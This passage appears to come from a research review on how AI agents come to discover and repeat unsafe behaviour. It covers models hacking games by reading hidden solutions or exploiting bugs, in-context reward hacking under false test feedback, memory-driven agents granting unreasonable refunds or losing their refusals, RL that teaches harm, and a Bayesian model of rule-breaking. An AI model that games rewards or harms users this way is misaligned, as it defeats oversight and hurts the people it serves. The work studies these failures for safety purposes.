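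A late first hack followed by rapid repetition matches what the discovery example predicts, and a test of one game would often have missed it. The evidence that one hack leads to the next is weaker. Roth and colleagues compared the hack rate after an earlier hack with the overall rate. If some runs were more prone to hacking, the rate after a hack would be higher even if the model had learned nothing from it. The software also counts any reading of the file as a hack, so the model may sometimes have made its first "hack" by accident while looking around. A researcher could separate these explanations by inserting the record of a hack into runs that had none and deleting it from runs that had one.

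Other tests by Roth and colleagues fit the idea that models look for shortcuts when honest play earns little reward. In single games, most models hacked more as the game became harder, for instance when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't eliminate them. A model that avoids one shortcut may still take others. Across the full set of games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs.

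### When the feedback is wrong

False feedback can also lead an agent away from good behaviour. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with programming problems in their paper on *COBALT*, a method for training models to revise programs over several turns. They swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so no correct program could pass both. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could then rewrite the program.

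All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate as they revised. For most, the largest drop came at the first revision. The most common error was to reject the original reading of the problem and write a program that solved a different problem. Chen and colleagues count this as in-context reward hacking, although a model that treats a false test as correct is hardly exploiting it.

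Some changes to the weights increased these errors and others reduced them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems raised their number from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B. When the researchers added contexts with false test results to the training, but still based the reward on correct hidden tests, the number fell to 85. Over eight turns, the model's accuracy on the altered problems fell from 47.0% to 41.4% without this addition and rose by 2.8 points to 50.5% with it, even though no training context was longer than three turns. In a second model, R1-Distill 8B, the same addition reduced the errors less, from 196 to 119.

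GPT-5 identified and sorted the errors behind these counts, and a model that starts with more correct programs has more it can break. The accuracy figures are more reliable, and they support the same conclusion. With the protection, Qwen3 8B also did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with accurate feedback, apparently because it had become more reluctant to revise.

This training separates the feedback in the context from the reward that updates the weights, so the model learns when to discount what it reads. Ackerman and Panickssery got a similar benefit from training on contexts full of unsafe answers. For an agent like SCARED, the equivalent would be to falsify some of the cost readings in its context during training while still penalising it for the true costs.

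### Experience stored between tasks

Many language-model agents keep notes on finished tasks and retrieve the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. This lets them use experience from earlier contexts even though their weights stay fixed.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a case that closely resembles the discovery example. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which stored its past actions and the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds they tested it on ten requests. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is a plausible cause of the collapse, but the size of the collapse is uncertain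 because each test had only ten requests.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories in sales, service, medicine and finance, and put them in the contexts of seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the histories, no model did anything unsafe. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would gather such experience by itself.

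Their best-known result comes from SE-Agent, a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it drew from them. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
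| Wrote the harmful code successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The caution was an instruction to treat the memories as reference only and decide independently. With memory but no caution, a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the agent's willingness changed more than the success rate suggests. However, the agent with memory also had a longer prompt, so the test can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of prompt length. The test also covers only one agent and one set of requests.

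*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing control by giving seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks and then testing them on harmful ones. With a fixed store of memories, all seven became less safe on all three benchmarks. In a second experiment, the agents kept adding memories as they worked. For comparison, the researchers also ran the agents with extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories. The table gives the share of harmful web-browsing tasks that succeeded.

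| Model | Without memories | With harmless memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The last column stays close to the first, so the content of the memories caused most of the change. The control doesn't identify which part of the content mattered, because extra instructions differ from a record of past actions in several ways. When Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, they found the memories mostly supplied routines for completing a task and gave no guidance on when to stop. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe, and safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

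Some of the increase in unsafe behaviour occurred because the agents became better at completing tasks. In 18% to 39% of the cases that became unsafe in a set of simulated household tasks, depending on the model, the memories had mainly corrected formatting errors that had previously made the agent fail.

Zhao and colleagues also let agents store experience from 50 harmful tasks. Agents that stored memories of carrying out these tasks became steadily less safe. Storing memories of refusing them largely prevented the decline, but it also made the agents refuse too much and so complete fewer harmless tasks, much as over-cautious safety training does.

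Nothing in these memories rewarded harm, except in the customer-service simulation and the researchers' invented histories. The agents became more likely to try unsafe behaviour without having discovered that it is rewarded, which undermines the discovery example's assumption of a constant probability. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour with a fixed store of harmless memories was 50%, about 1.35 times its rate without them. In the discovery example, an increase of that size would raise the chance of trying the unsafe action within 50 episodes from 5% to about 6.5%. SE-Agent's 34-fold increase would raise it to about 82%. These figures are illustrations, since the measured rates describe responses to harmful requests and not an agent's own exploration.

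### Safety training as a buffer

The best evidence that safety training delays discovery comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on conversations with simulated users. Half the users gave high ratings to responses that would harm them, such as encouragement to start smoking. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses and the update favoured those that scored better than the rest, so training can't reinforce a harmful response that the model never writes.

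In a setting where the model acted as a life coach, larger models learned much less harmful behaviour than smaller ones. Size alone doesn't explain this, because among models of about 7 billion parameters, the chat models learned little or no harmful behaviour, while two models without chat and safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The comparison can't completely isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat models had also learned to follow instructions.

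One model behaved as we would expect from the discovery example. Qwen1.5-Chat with 4 billion parameters showed no selective harm during the first half of training, then rapidly became more harmful and overtook the two smallest models. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that its safety training suppressed the behaviour until something overcame that training. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions also showed no selective harm at first but stayed far safer, so nobody could have told the three apart by testing them before training.

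The buffer did not appear in every setting. When the model acted as a general assistant giving advice, or answered political questions, larger models learned more harmful behaviour than smaller ones. This seems to be partly because the life-coach role prompted the larger models to be careful, while in the other settings they were better at noticing which users wanted approval. In the life-coach setting, safe responses could also earn high ratings, so the models had less to gain from harmful ones. Eshuijs and colleagues add that the buffer disappears when a model trains on responses it didn't write, but their main experiments don't include that comparison.

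A safe start may protect an in-context learner less than it protects these models. During training, each model wrote about 1,500 responses to users who would reward harm. A harmful response with a probability of 0.001 would have had a 78% chance of appearing at least once. But one appearance changes the weights only slightly, so the model would have to write such responses repeatedly before they became common. An in-context learner could adopt the behaviour after finding it once if a single reward is enough to change its policy.

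### How long a good record lasts

An agent with a long record of safe behaviour might still resist after it finds that unsafe behaviour pays. Brennan and colleagues worked out how long it would resist in a simple model. Their agent can either complete its task by breaking a rule or keep the rule, and it counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice. After n_H occasions that rewarded keeping the rule and n later ones that rewarded breaking it, the agent breaks it with probability

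(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n),

where α and β describe the prior and act like extra observations on each side.

If α and β are both 1 and the agent has had 100 occasions of the first kind, it starts with about a 1% chance of breaking the rule. It needs 100 occasions of the second kind before it breaks the rule half the time, but it will more likely than not have broken it at least once after only 12. In general, the number of occasions needed to reach a 50% chance grows in proportion to the length of the agent's good record, but the number before a first violation grows only with the square root of that length. Running four times as many copies roughly halves the wait for the first violation by any of them.

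The model leaves out incomplete learning, because the agent finds out which choice the environment rewards no matter which one it makes. If it learned only from its own violations, and each one was rewarded, the same formula would give a longer wait. The chance of at least one violation would pass 50% after about 71 occasions, and reversal would take about 624 occasions on average.

All of this depends on the agent remembering its record. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation, so that older experience counts for less. Such a learner reverses within seven occasions, however long its good record, and probably commits its first violation within five. An in-context learner with a sliding window is similar, because it can't use safe episodes that have dropped out of the window. Its protection then comes from the prior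 in its weights.

How well a prior protects depends on its form as well as its strength. The table compares four priors. The second column gives the expected number of violations over 139 occasions in an environment that never rewards breaking the rule. The last two columns apply to an agent that keeps its full record of 100 occasions in that environment and then enters one that always rewards breaking the rule.

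| Prior | Expected violations | First violation likely after | Reversal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong view (β = 1) | 4.5 | 12 | 100 |
| Strong but graded (β = 10,000) | 0.014 | 119 | 10,099 |
| 99% sure that breaking the rule never pays | 0.010 | 12 | 100 |
| Absolute prohibition | 0 | never | never |

The agent that is 99% sure has slightly fewer expected violations than the one with the strong but graded prior. But the first time its environment rewards breaking the rule, it learns that its belief was false, and from then on it behaves like an agent that never had a strong view. The same event barely changes the belief of the agent with the graded prior, because it is one observation against ten thousand. Experience can't overturn the prohibition, even if the rule turns out to be wrong.
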